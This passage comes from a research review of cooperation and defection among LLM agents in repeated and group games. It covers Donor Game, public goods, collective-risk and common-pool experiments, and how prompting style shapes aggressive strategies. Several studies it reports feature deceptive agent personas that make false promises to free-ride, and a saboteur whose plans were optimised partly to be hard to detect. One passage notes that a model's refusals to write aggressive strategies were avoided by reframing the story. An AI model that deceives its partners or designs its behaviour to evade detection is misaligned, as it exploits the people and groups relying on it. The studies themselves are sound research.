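Five runs are very little evidence for this. Even if the first generation's generosity had no influence, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three successes were the three most generous starts. The starting levels also depended on chance differences in the strategies the model wrote, so a more generous start may have had better strategies in other respects. In the best run of each model, Gemini 1.5 Flash began almost as generously as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but showed no comparable growth.

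The strategies that new agents write may matter more than the population's starting mix. In those best runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous. The average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. A Moran process that only copies existing players cannot show such a drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains shrank when donors could see only one round back.

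Later work gives little reason to expect the ranking of the companies to last. GPT-4o came last in the Donor Game, but Zúñiga Bolívar judged GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four Western models in the May study. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* ranks another small OpenAI model, GPT-5 Nano, last of 25 models, with a cooperation rate of 1.5%. The two later results come from different games, played in different ways, and neither study tested the Donor Game threshold. Testing it would take many more runs, with the experimenters setting the first generation's donations.

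Vallinder and Hughes proposed letting agents gossip about one another as a next step. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) applies that idea to self-interested agents in a repeated donation game and analyzes when public gossip can support cooperation. It argues that a self-interested agent gives only if it expects others to treat it better for having given. If so, initial generosity would last only where later partners can learn about it.

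## Selfish agents in larger groups

In a two-player game, a player who stops cooperating after a defection hurts only the defector. In a group that shares one outcome, the same response also hurts the members who cooperated. The defector loses little from any one member's retaliation, and if players see only how many others cooperated, they can't tell whom to retaliate against.

### Three group games

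The largest experiment with groups uses three games. In each game, $c$ of the $n$ players cooperate in a given round.

In the public goods game, each of $n$ players either contributes 1 point to a shared fund or keeps it. The fund is doubled and split equally among all players, so if $c$ players contribute, everyone receives $2c/n$ points, and those who didn't contribute also keep their 1 point.

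In the collective-risk game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half its members contribute ($c \ge n/2$). Everyone receives 2 points if the group avoids the disaster and none otherwise. Each player who didn't contribute again keeps 1 point.

In the common-pool game, $n$ players harvest a stock $S$ that regrows. A cooperator takes $S/2n$ and a defector takes $S/n$, so $c$ cooperators leave $S' = Sc/2n$. The stock then grows to $S' + 2S'(1 - S'/K)$, up to its capacity $K$. Half the stock remains and recovers fully if everyone cooperates, but nothing is left to regrow if everyone defects.

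The next table shows what one player would earn over 20 rounds if all the others always cooperated, with $K = 4n$.

| Game | Always cooperating | Always defecting, group of 4 | Always defecting, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| Collective-risk | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Common-pool | 40 | 46 | 79 |

In the public goods game, a player gets back half a point for each point it contributes in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, one greedy player in a group of four depletes the stock enough to lose most of what it gains, but one in a group of 64 hardly affects the stock and earns almost twice as much as the others.

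Retaliation also weakens as groups grow. In the two-player dilemma, a player who switches from cooperation to defection cuts a constant defector's payoff from 5 to 1. In the public goods game, a player who stops contributing lowers the defector's payoff by $2/n$, which is 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.03 points in a group of 64. Every other member loses the same amount.

Players could retaliate together by all ceasing to contribute as soon as one player does. Defecting would then hurt the defector in a group of any size, but a single mistake would also end cooperation. With 10% noise, at least one intended contribution fails in 34% of rounds in a group of four, and in 99.9% of rounds in a group of 64. A more lenient rule, such as contributing as long as half the others do, keeps cooperation going after mistakes but lets a few defectors free-ride indefinitely.

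### Welfare in every mix of attitudes

Willis and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for these games with a Collective or a Selfish attitude. They used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game, 9,216 in total across the models. Each game lasted 20 rounds without noise or messages, and players saw only how many others had cooperated.

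Each model translated its own strategies into Python, and the researchers kept any program that ran, even if its logic was wrong. Some of the differences between models may therefore be due to programming skill.

To see how the models' programs behaved, the researchers ran each one against all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' behaviour in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. Each cell gives the average cooperation rate of Collective strategies, then of Selfish ones.

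| Model | Public goods | Collective-risk | Common-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

These averages give equal weight to histories that would rarely occur in a real game, but they show that the attitudes differ in the intended direction. Oddly, in the common-pool game, the strategies that the models wrote for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish strategies than to those written for the other three Collective words.

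The researchers then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players from each model's strategies, in every mix of Collective and Selfish, and ran each mix 200 times. They measured welfare as the group's total payoff, on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest). In the public goods game, this equals the percentage of moves that are contributions.

For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare in the public goods game collapses when the share of Collective strategies falls to around 40%. Groups made up entirely of Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies score close to zero.

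The programs suggest why there is a threshold. The Collective strategy closest to GPT-5.4 Mini's average contributes in the first round, and after that only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5's equivalent always contributes if at least half the others did. It contributes with a probability of 70% if at least a quarter did, 40% if at least a tenth did, and 25% otherwise. Suppose that all Collective players in a very large group use one of these rules and all Selfish players always defect. Contributions then settle at these levels:

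| Collective share of the group | Contributing under GPT-5.4 Mini's rule | Contributing under Claude Haiku 4.5's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 45% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 12% |

A small change in the population mix can therefore end cooperation even among players who all want to cooperate. The observed threshold is closer to 40% than 50%, presumably because the full libraries also contain more lenient strategies.

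Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has the least cooperative Collective strategies in the public goods game, yet its groups keep good welfare even when every member is Selfish. Its Selfish strategies are much more likely than the other models' to contribute in the first round, which gives conditional strategies something to reciprocate. In the common-pool game, the same model does well in every mix of four players, but an all-Collective group of 64 reaches only 50% welfare, a failure that would not be visible in four-player tests. All-Collective groups of the other two models do well at every size.

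In the collective-risk game, welfare is highest when exactly half the group contributes. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches high welfare with about 40% Collective players, GPT-5.4 Mini with about 45% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with about 50%. Adding more Collective players lowers welfare because their extra contributions achieve nothing. In a group of 64, welfare would be 75% if everyone contributed and 24% if nobody did.

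### Imitation among 512 users

Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In each generation the assistants played at least four games in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one randomly chosen peer and copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_{\text{peer}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

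where both payoffs $\pi$ are on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible difference raises this only to 73%. The simulation also replaced each user's model and attitude at random with a small probability, 0.25% each per generation, so no type could disappear for good.

If payoffs made no difference, half the users would be Collective on average. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs.

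| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective-risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective-risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common-pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common-pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

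Selfish users are the majority everywhere except in common-pool groups of four. In groups of 64, welfare is very low in all three games. In the collective-risk game it is 23%, which is no better than if nobody contributed.

In groups of four, Collective users are most common in the common-pool game, where a lone defector gains least, and least common in the collective-risk game, where it gains most. This pattern does not hold in groups of 64, where the common-pool game still has the most Collective users even though a lone defector now gains most there.

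Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of Collective players by chance, and those players earn a lot. When half the users are Collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four and almost no groups of 64. But these chance groupings should matter less if users play more games before comparing payoffs. When the researchers raised the minimum from 4 games to 16, the Collective shares in groups of four barely changed, to 40%, 19% and 54%.

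Influence over the other players may matter more. In a group of four, each player is one of only three that any other player responds to, so its cooperation can keep theirs going. In a group of 64, it is one of 63, so its cooperation has less influence on theirs.

The simulated users respond only to payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar assistant or dislike a selfish one, which would slow the shift. But stronger selection generally reduced the Collective share further.

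### A free-rider that the others can't exclude

In the two-player experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, messages drove out the deceptive persona. A four-player version had the opposite result. In each round, agents running on Gemma-3-12B either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Harvesters shared the apples equally, while cleaners got nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two of the four agents had to clean to stop it from building up. Above a certain level, waste reduced the supply of apples, eventually to zero.

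The researchers put one agent with a different persona among three identical residents. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Group | Newcomer, no messages | Each resident, no messages | Newcomer, messages | Each resident, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |
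| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | 1.86 | 2.64 | 0.79 | 3.32 |

Without messages, a neutral newcomer among benevolent residents earned slightly more than a deceptive one. Free-riding therefore did not require deception, since any agent that harvested while the others cleaned would profit. With messages, the neutral newcomer's payoff fell to 1.50, while the deceptive newcomer's lead over the residents grew about three and a half times.

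The deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, compared with under 1% for the other personas. Residents of the groups they joined cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds when messages were available, and in 62% to 63% when they were not. The extra cleaning raised the group's total payoff, but the deceptive agent took more than the whole gain.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues say this happens partly because nobody can withhold a clean environment from one agent, and partly because blame is anonymous. The first reason looks stronger, because the prompt listed each labelled agent's past actions, so the residents could have worked out who was harvesting. But they could not punish that agent without losing their own apples too. In the two-player game, an agent that had caught its partner lying could punish it by defecting.

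A free-rider can also destroy the resource it depends on. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated a fishery with four agents, one of which they made uncooperative. The agents could discuss catch limits before fishing, and the simulation ran for up to 12 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds the fish stock lasted.

| Model | All cooperative | One uncooperative |
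|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's summary reports that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two OpenAI models. Mistral 7B's agents exhausted the stock in the first round even without a saboteur.

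The right-hand column averages results across six kinds of bad behaviour, including greed, deception, threats and panic buying. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy agents and agents that rushed to fish before others destroyed the stock almost at once. Deceptive agents took longer, and agents that only punished overfishing did the least damage.

These figures describe a planned attack more than ordinary selfishness. A separate program wrote several plans for the uncooperative agent and chose the one that scored best on how closely it followed the intended behaviour, how profitable and persuasive it was, and how hard it was to detect. The program then revised the plan every turn. When it wrote only a single plan and didn't revise it, a combined measure of the fishery's health fell from 100 to 51. Choosing the best-scoring of several plans lowered it to 27. As the fishery collapsed, the average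 catch per agent in the uncooperative agent's group also fell, from 120 to 55 with GPT-5-mini.

### Adding cooperators or random players

Including cooperators doesn't always help either. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran societies of five agents and instructed none, two or all five to be "resilient cooperators", which meant forgiving occasional defections, retaliating only briefly and cooperating to the end. The other agents had no special instructions. Every agent played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with each of the other four in turn, without learning who they were, and saw anonymous statistics from earlier matches.

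The table shows how much the uninstructed agents' cooperation rate changed when two of the five agents were resilient cooperators, compared with none.

| Model | Type | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | +12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning | +1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | instruction-tuned | −9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | −12 |

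Jung and colleagues conclude that resilient cooperators help models trained to reason at length before answering but not ordinary instruction-tuned ones. They tested only five small models, one of which barely changed, so the evidence for a general rule is weak. Each model's response to individual partners may explain the result better. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, while Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 12 points less. A model that responds to generosity by defecting will cooperate less when more of its partners are generous.

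The selfish agents also influenced the resilient cooperators. In all five models, resilient cooperators cooperated less when they made up two of the five agents than when every agent was a resilient cooperator, by 4 points for Qwen3-8B and 24 for Gemma-3-12B. Because the agents met in pairs, resilient cooperators could stop cooperating with a defecting partner without hurting anyone else, even though they didn't know who the partner was. Anonymity between matches hinders reciprocity much less than having the whole group share an outcome.

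In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents running on Llama 4 on a grid, where payoffs came from pairs of neighbours. Each agent made one choice per round that applied to all four of its neighbours, so it could not punish one without defecting against the others. The researchers then replaced some agents with players that chose at random.

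As the share of random players rose from zero to 40%, a measure called "cooperation persistence" rose from 0.58 to 0.65, then fell to 0.52 at 90%. This measure counts how often a player repeats its previous move, whether cooperation or defection, so a rise doesn't mean that cooperation lasted longer.

But the rise is larger than it looks, because random players repeat their last move only half the time. With 40% random players and a population average of 0.65, the Llama agents must have repeated their moves about 75% of the time, up from 58%. They seem to have responded less to their neighbours when some neighbours were unpredictable.

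When the researchers changed everyone's neighbours each round, adding 20% random players had almost no such effect. By the same calculation, the Llama agents on the grid repeated 61% of their moves with or without the random players. The effect may therefore depend on having the same neighbours throughout, although the researchers simulated most conditions only once.

### When partners change, and what restores cooperation

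In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players can profit by slightly undercutting the other's price.

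In repeated play, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see their new partners' recent actions. One version also showed how those partners' earlier opponents had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a third party move for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegated and defecting otherwise. Under a contract, players agreed on payments that depended on their actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

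The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what everyone earns if all defect and 100% is what everyone earns if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Public goods, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 32% | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, with earlier opponents | 23% | 36% | 10% |
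| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Repeated play is less than half as effective in the three-player game as in the prisoner's dilemma. The games also have different payoffs, so the third player may not fully explain the gap. Three of the six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B) also often defected in the first round of the public goods game, even when they would meet the same players again.

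Changing partners cuts the gains from repeated play by about half or more. With reputation information, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A few defectors can therefore cause defection among players who would otherwise have cooperated. Showing players more of a partner's history made matters worse, although in theory it should help them tell a selfish defection from a justified punishment.

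Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned the most. In the repeated public goods game, this raised payoffs from 33% to 99% of the way to their level under full cooperation. Against the final population, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned almost the maximum of 1.5 points a round, while the other three models earned 1.2 to 1.3.

This seems to contradict the results of Willis and colleagues, where imitation favoured selfish users in the public goods game, but the two simulations differ in the alternatives available. Tewolde and colleagues started with six models under identical instructions, and a model that died out couldn't return, whereas Willis and colleagues explicitly offered a Selfish attitude and kept reintroducing it. Both simulations spread whatever earns more, as does the Moran process in the two-player studies, so the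 selection rules by themselves don't favour different attitudes.

In a repeated game with two other players, a model that defects soon loses their cooperation and scores badly. In a group of 64, it can keep its gains for much longer because no single player's response hurts it.

None of the *CoopEval* games has more than three players, so it is uncertain whether these arrangements would work in the larger groups. A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates has the same weakness as strict retaliation, because one refusal among 64 players ends cooperation. Contracts look more promising, because in the public goods game used by Willis and colleagues a player gains only $1 - 2/n$ points by not contributing, which is always less than 1. A contract that made each non-contributor transfer 1 point to the other players would therefore make contributing the better choice in a group of any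 size, if everyone accepted it.

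## Prompting style when a model writes a whole strategy

A prompt that asks a model to write a strategy combines an attitude instruction, which sets the aim, with a prompt style, which covers everything else, such as whether the text describes a game or a trade dispute and whether the model can revise its answer. In their 2026 study of group games, Willis and colleagues kept one fixed text per game and changed only the attitude instruction, a single word that told the model to design an "altruistic" or a "selfish" strategy.

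Models behave differently when the prompt gives them a different aim. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling five models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to constant defection. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2 write programs that could read an opponent's code. Some agents had to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some could deceive where it helped. Only the agents allowed to deceive wrote feints into their programs. They also tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't earn substantially more than those opponents.

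A prompt's style can't be fully separated from its aim, even when only the style is meant to change. The fixed text in the group games also asked for a strategy that was adaptive and robust to many kinds of opponent. A program that defects every time is selfish but not adaptive, so this request may lead a model to write a milder strategy.

### Default, Refine and Prose

Willis and colleagues introduced the three styles in their 2025 study, and both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies reuse them. The answers in the last column are invented.

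| Style | What the model does | What an Aggressive answer might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Reads the rules and payoffs, then writes a strategy | Defect in every round. |
| Refine | Writes a Default strategy, lists its weaknesses, then rewrites it | Constant defection leads to 1 point a round, so offer cooperation after ten rounds of mutual defection, and defect occasionally once the other player cooperates. |
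| Prose | Reads a story and plans for it, then learns the rules of the game and adapts the plan | "Demand concessions first, then reward them" becomes "defect first, then cooperate while the other player does". |

In Refine, the model writes the criticism itself, without seeing any match results. Prose uses four stories, one of them a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, and avoids game theory terms. The stories only partly hid the underlying game. Willis and colleagues found that the strategies were still game-theoretic, apparently because the models recognised the structure of the situation.

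### What self-critique does to payoffs

The payoff ratio compares how well the two attitudes score. Write $u(A,C)$ for the average payoff of an Aggressive player against a Cooperative one, and so on, with $N$ for Neutral. Then

$$\text{payoff ratio} = \frac{u(A,A)+u(A,C)+u(A,N)}{u(C,A)+u(C,C)+u(C,N)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the two attitudes earn the same on average, and a lower ratio means Cooperative players earn more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Default, the ratio is (1.00 + 1.89 + 1.86)/(1.89 + 2.98 + 2.99), or 0.60. Zúñiga Bolívar defined this measure, the Index of Differential Capabilities, in the May 2026 study.

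Each cell below gives the value under Default, then under Refine, both without noise. The two payoff columns show averages over the three kinds of opponent.

| Model | Payoff ratio | Aggressive payoff | Cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 1.58 → 2.65 | 2.62 → 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 → 0.82 | 1.24 → 1.93 | 2.41 → 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 → 0.93 | 2.26 → 2.33 | 2.80 → 2.52 |
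| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 → 0.58 | 1.06 → 1.25 | 2.32 → 2.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 → 0.79 | 1.85 → 2.08 | 2.55 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 2.22 | 2.33 → 2.72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.61 → 0.77 | 1.61 → 2.07 | 2.63 → 2.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 1.82 → 1.98 | 2.59 → 2.34 |

With self-critique, the ratio rises in all eight models. The payoffs of the two 2024 models also rise, from 0.82 to 0.87 for ChatGPT-4o and from 0.60 to 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If self-critique made no difference, all ten would rise about once in a thousand times.

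This is mostly because refined Aggressive strategies cooperate more. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) gives this explanation for ChatGPT-4o and notes that the added cooperation raises both players' payoffs. Qwen3-Max is the clearest case among the newer models. Its Default Aggressive strategies never cooperate, and when they meet a Cooperative player, both sides earn 1.00 point a round. After self-critique, the Aggressive player earns 2.42 and its Cooperative opponent 2.19, which is possible only if the Aggressive player cooperates in at least 41% of rounds.

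The benefit extends beyond matches against the same model's strategies. The Aggressive agent did markedly better when Willis and colleagues repeated their tournament against human-written strategies with ChatGPT-4o's refined library.

But the ratio can also rise because Cooperative strategies earn less. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest ratio of any library, yet its Aggressive players earn only 0.07 points more than under Default. Its Cooperative players earn 0.28 points less, partly because two refined Cooperative strategies earn 2.69 when they play each other, compared with 3.00 for Default ones. In GLM-5.1, too, the fall in the Cooperative payoff raises the ratio more than the rise in the Aggressive payoff does. Self-critique seems to have made these models' Cooperative strategies more suspicious, although the payoffs alone aren't enough to confirm that.

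### Whether self-critique makes populations more aggressive

Both research groups warn that self-critique could make aggression more viable in deployed systems. The equilibrium shares partly support this warning. From a balanced start without noise, the Aggressive share is higher under Refine than under Default in all ten models. From an aggressive majority (the 8:2:2 mix), it is higher in nine of the ten.

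The size of the effect varies widely between models. In the 8:2:2 mix, Claude Sonnet 4.6's Aggressive share rises from 12% to 59%, while GPT-5.4 Mini's rises from 22% to 28%, a rise of about two standard errors. GPT-5.4 Mini's refined Aggressive strategies are still so hostile that they earn only 1.07 points a round when they play each other, so they remain easy to displace.

GPT-5.4 Mini's Cooperative share in the balanced mix also rises under Refine, from 53% to 70%. The gain comes entirely from Neutral, whose share falls from 45% to 26%. The Aggressive share rises from 2% to 4%, so the Cooperative gain is not evidence that self-critique made the population less aggressive.

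ChatGPT-4o is the exception in the 8:2:2 mix, where its Aggressive share falls from 66% under Default to 49% under Refine even though its payoff ratio rises. The ratio weights each kind of opponent equally, but most opponents in this mix are Aggressive. Against Aggressive opponents, Aggressive players earn more than Cooperative ones under Default but less under Refine (2.20 versus 2.53), so the invasion threshold disappears. The takeover formula gives 49% for the Refine payoffs, the same as the simulation.

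A higher Aggressive share is also a poor guide to how much cooperation a population loses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an all-Aggressive population earns 1.00 point a round under Default and 2.43 under Refine. For the 8:2:2 mix, the final population earns an estimated average of 2.75 points a round under Default and about 2.65 under Refine. These estimates weight each type's payoff by its equilibrium share and assume that a Neutral player earns as much against another Neutral player as a Cooperative player does. The Refine estimate would have been about 1.8 if its Aggressive players had been as hostile as those under Default.

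By the same rough calculation, the average score in GPT-5.4 Mini's final populations falls from about 2.5 points a round to 2.2. This is a larger drop than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, even though the Aggressive share rises by only 6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and by 47 for Claude. The drop occurs mainly because the refined Cooperative and Neutral strategies earn less when they play each other.

Repeated revision can lead models to either cooperation or exploitation. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy*, five models repeatedly rewrote complete Python strategies after seeing tournament results. They produced robust cooperative strategies that beat standard reciprocal ones, and deceptive strategies that built trust before exploiting it. Those models had results from real matches, whereas a model under Refine has to identify its strategy's weaknesses without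 them.

### Whether the label "Aggressive" still fits

Claude Sonnet 4.6's published payoffs imply that its Aggressive strategies cooperate with Cooperative ones in 79% to 89% of rounds under Refine, up from 30% under Default, so they are hard to call aggressive in the ordinary sense. Zúñiga Bolívar measured the difference between the average cooperation rates of Cooperative and Aggressive players, which for this model shrinks from 56 percentage points under Default to 16 under Refine. The difference shrinks under Refine in all eight newer models.

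Willis and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some Aggressive strategies might not behave aggressively, and they published cooperation rates only for the Default style. Their 2026 study applies a stricter test, comparing the distance between the average Collective and Selfish strategies with the typical spread within each set. In three of the nine combinations of model and game, the distance was smaller than the spread. Running this test on refined strategies would show how much of the intended contrast remains after refinement.

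Cooperating more often doesn't rule out exploitation, though. The next table shows how many more points per round an Aggressive player scores than its Cooperative opponent when there is no noise. A gap of 0.50 means that the Aggressive player defects 10 percentage points more often than its opponent.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
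| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

Most Default aggressors score no higher than their opponents, because retaliation quickly cancels any advantage. Under Refine, the aggressors' lead over their opponents grows in every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it stays tiny, so the label "Aggressive" barely describes its refined strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refined aggressors also cooperate more than its Default ones, but they earn 2.29 points a round while their Cooperative opponents earn 1.47. They fit the label better than the Default versions, which defected almost all the time without gaining an advantage.

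This difference probably reflects what each model treated as a flaw. A model that criticises an aggressive strategy for starting needless fights will make it gentler, and one that criticises it for getting caught will make it more cunning. Reading the released strategies would show which kind of change is more common.

### Putting the task in a story

Among the eight newer models, Prose also raises the Aggressive share in the 8:2:2 mix by 11 to 41 percentage points compared with Default, though for opposite reasons in different models.

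With GPT-5.4 Mini, the story makes aggressors milder. They earn 1.98 points a round from each other, up from 1.02, and when they meet Cooperative players, both sides earn about 2.39. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the story makes Cooperative players weaker. They earn 2.57 from each other, down from 3.00, and only 0.985 from aggressors, slightly less than always defecting would guarantee. With Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, Cooperative strategies still cooperate well with one another but become much easier to exploit.

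ChatGPT-4o's Aggressive share in the 8:2:2 mix instead fell from 66% to 35%. Under Prose, its aggressors did slightly better against the other attitudes but worse against each other, which weakens an aggressive majority.

The May paper describes the payoff ratio as rising from Default to Prose to Refine, with GPT-5.4 Mini as the only exception. In its own table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only non-Chinese model that follows that order. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly higher ratio under Prose than under Refine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lower ratio under Prose than under Default. Three of the four Chinese models also follow the order, and Kimi K2.5 does not.

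Presenting the game as a story can help cooperation when there is noise. With 10% noise, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Cooperative strategies playing each other earned 2.07 points a round under the Default prompt and 2.51 under Prose. Willis and colleagues suggest that the realistic setting helped the model account for accidental hostility. But under Prose, the strategies for the three attitudes also became nearly indistinguishable, earning between 2.19 and 2.53 in every pairing, so the model may have written much the same strategy whichever attitude the prompt named.

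The story can also affect whether the model agrees to write the strategy. One of the original stories was about academic researchers who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Willis and colleagues moved a similar situation to commercial engineering, and refusals stopped being a problem. They don't report how often the model refused.

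The refusals suggest that the model was responding to the setting as well as the incentives, since hiding results breaches scientific norms while keeping a commercial design secret is normal business. Changing the story let the researchers collect a full set of 25 Aggressive strategies, but their results then describe only a model that complies. In real use, a refusal would keep one aggressive agent out of the population, an effect that an equilibrium share doesn't measure.

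### Prompt style compared with provider

The May paper's abstract calls the provider "the strongest correlate of equilibrium outcomes". The paper mainly compares provider with model generation, and it warns that its design can't separate the effects of alignment training and coding ability. Prompt style should also be compared with provider, and in the 8:2:2 mix without noise it is the stronger correlate.

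Under Default, the Aggressive shares of the four Western models range from 12% to 36%, a spread of 24 percentage points. The spread across models is wider under Refine and Prose, at 34 and 33 points. Changing only the prompt style shifts the Aggressive share by 24 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison slightly favors a wider spread across models, because there are four models and three styles.

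In an analysis of variance across all twelve Western shares, prompt style accounts for 54% of the variation, the model for 25%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. When the four Chinese models are added, prompt style accounts for 48% and the model for 31%. The gap also depends on the conditions. Among the Western models, prompt style accounts for 39% and the model for 33% from a balanced start without noise, while each accounts for 44% in the 8:2:2 mix with noise.

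Most of the style effect in the 8:2:2 mix is the difference between Default and the other two styles. The Western models average 24% Aggressive takeovers under Default and 51% under both Refine and Prose. The two more elaborate requests for aggression tend to produce better strategies than the plain request, which tends to produce blunt, self-defeating ones.

The May paper supports its claim of provider differences with two comparisons in which both the model and the prompt change. It compares Gemini 2.5 Flash under Prose (65%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Default (12%) and GPT-5.4 Mini under Default (22%), and reports z-scores of 17.2 and 13.7. When all three models use Default, Gemini 2.5 Flash has 24%, which is still clearly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a z-score of about 5) but indistinguishable from GPT-5.4 Mini. Changing only the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Default to Refine, gives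 a z-score of 15.5.

The ranking of the models also changes with prompting style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists an aggressive majority best of the four Western models under Default, but under Refine it does better than only Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar groups Kimi K2.5 with Qwen3-Max as resistant to takeover in the August study, but under Prose Kimi K2.5 has 57% Aggressive takeovers, more than the 48% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the supposedly vulnerable pair. However, GLM-5.1 has the highest Aggressive share of the four Chinese models under every style. Differences in coding skill can't explain this, because one converter translated all their strategies.

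*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* independently supports a provider effect. Across 25 models that chose every move, provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than model size, reasoning capability or generation. Even so, Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger models about 70%. Every model received the same form of prompt, so the study can't show whether provider would still matter most if the wording varied.

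## Framing, persona format and language when a model chooses each move

Unlike a model that reads its prompt once and writes a whole strategy, a model that chooses each move rereads the prompt every round, so even a small effect of the wording can recur throughout a game and provoke the other player.

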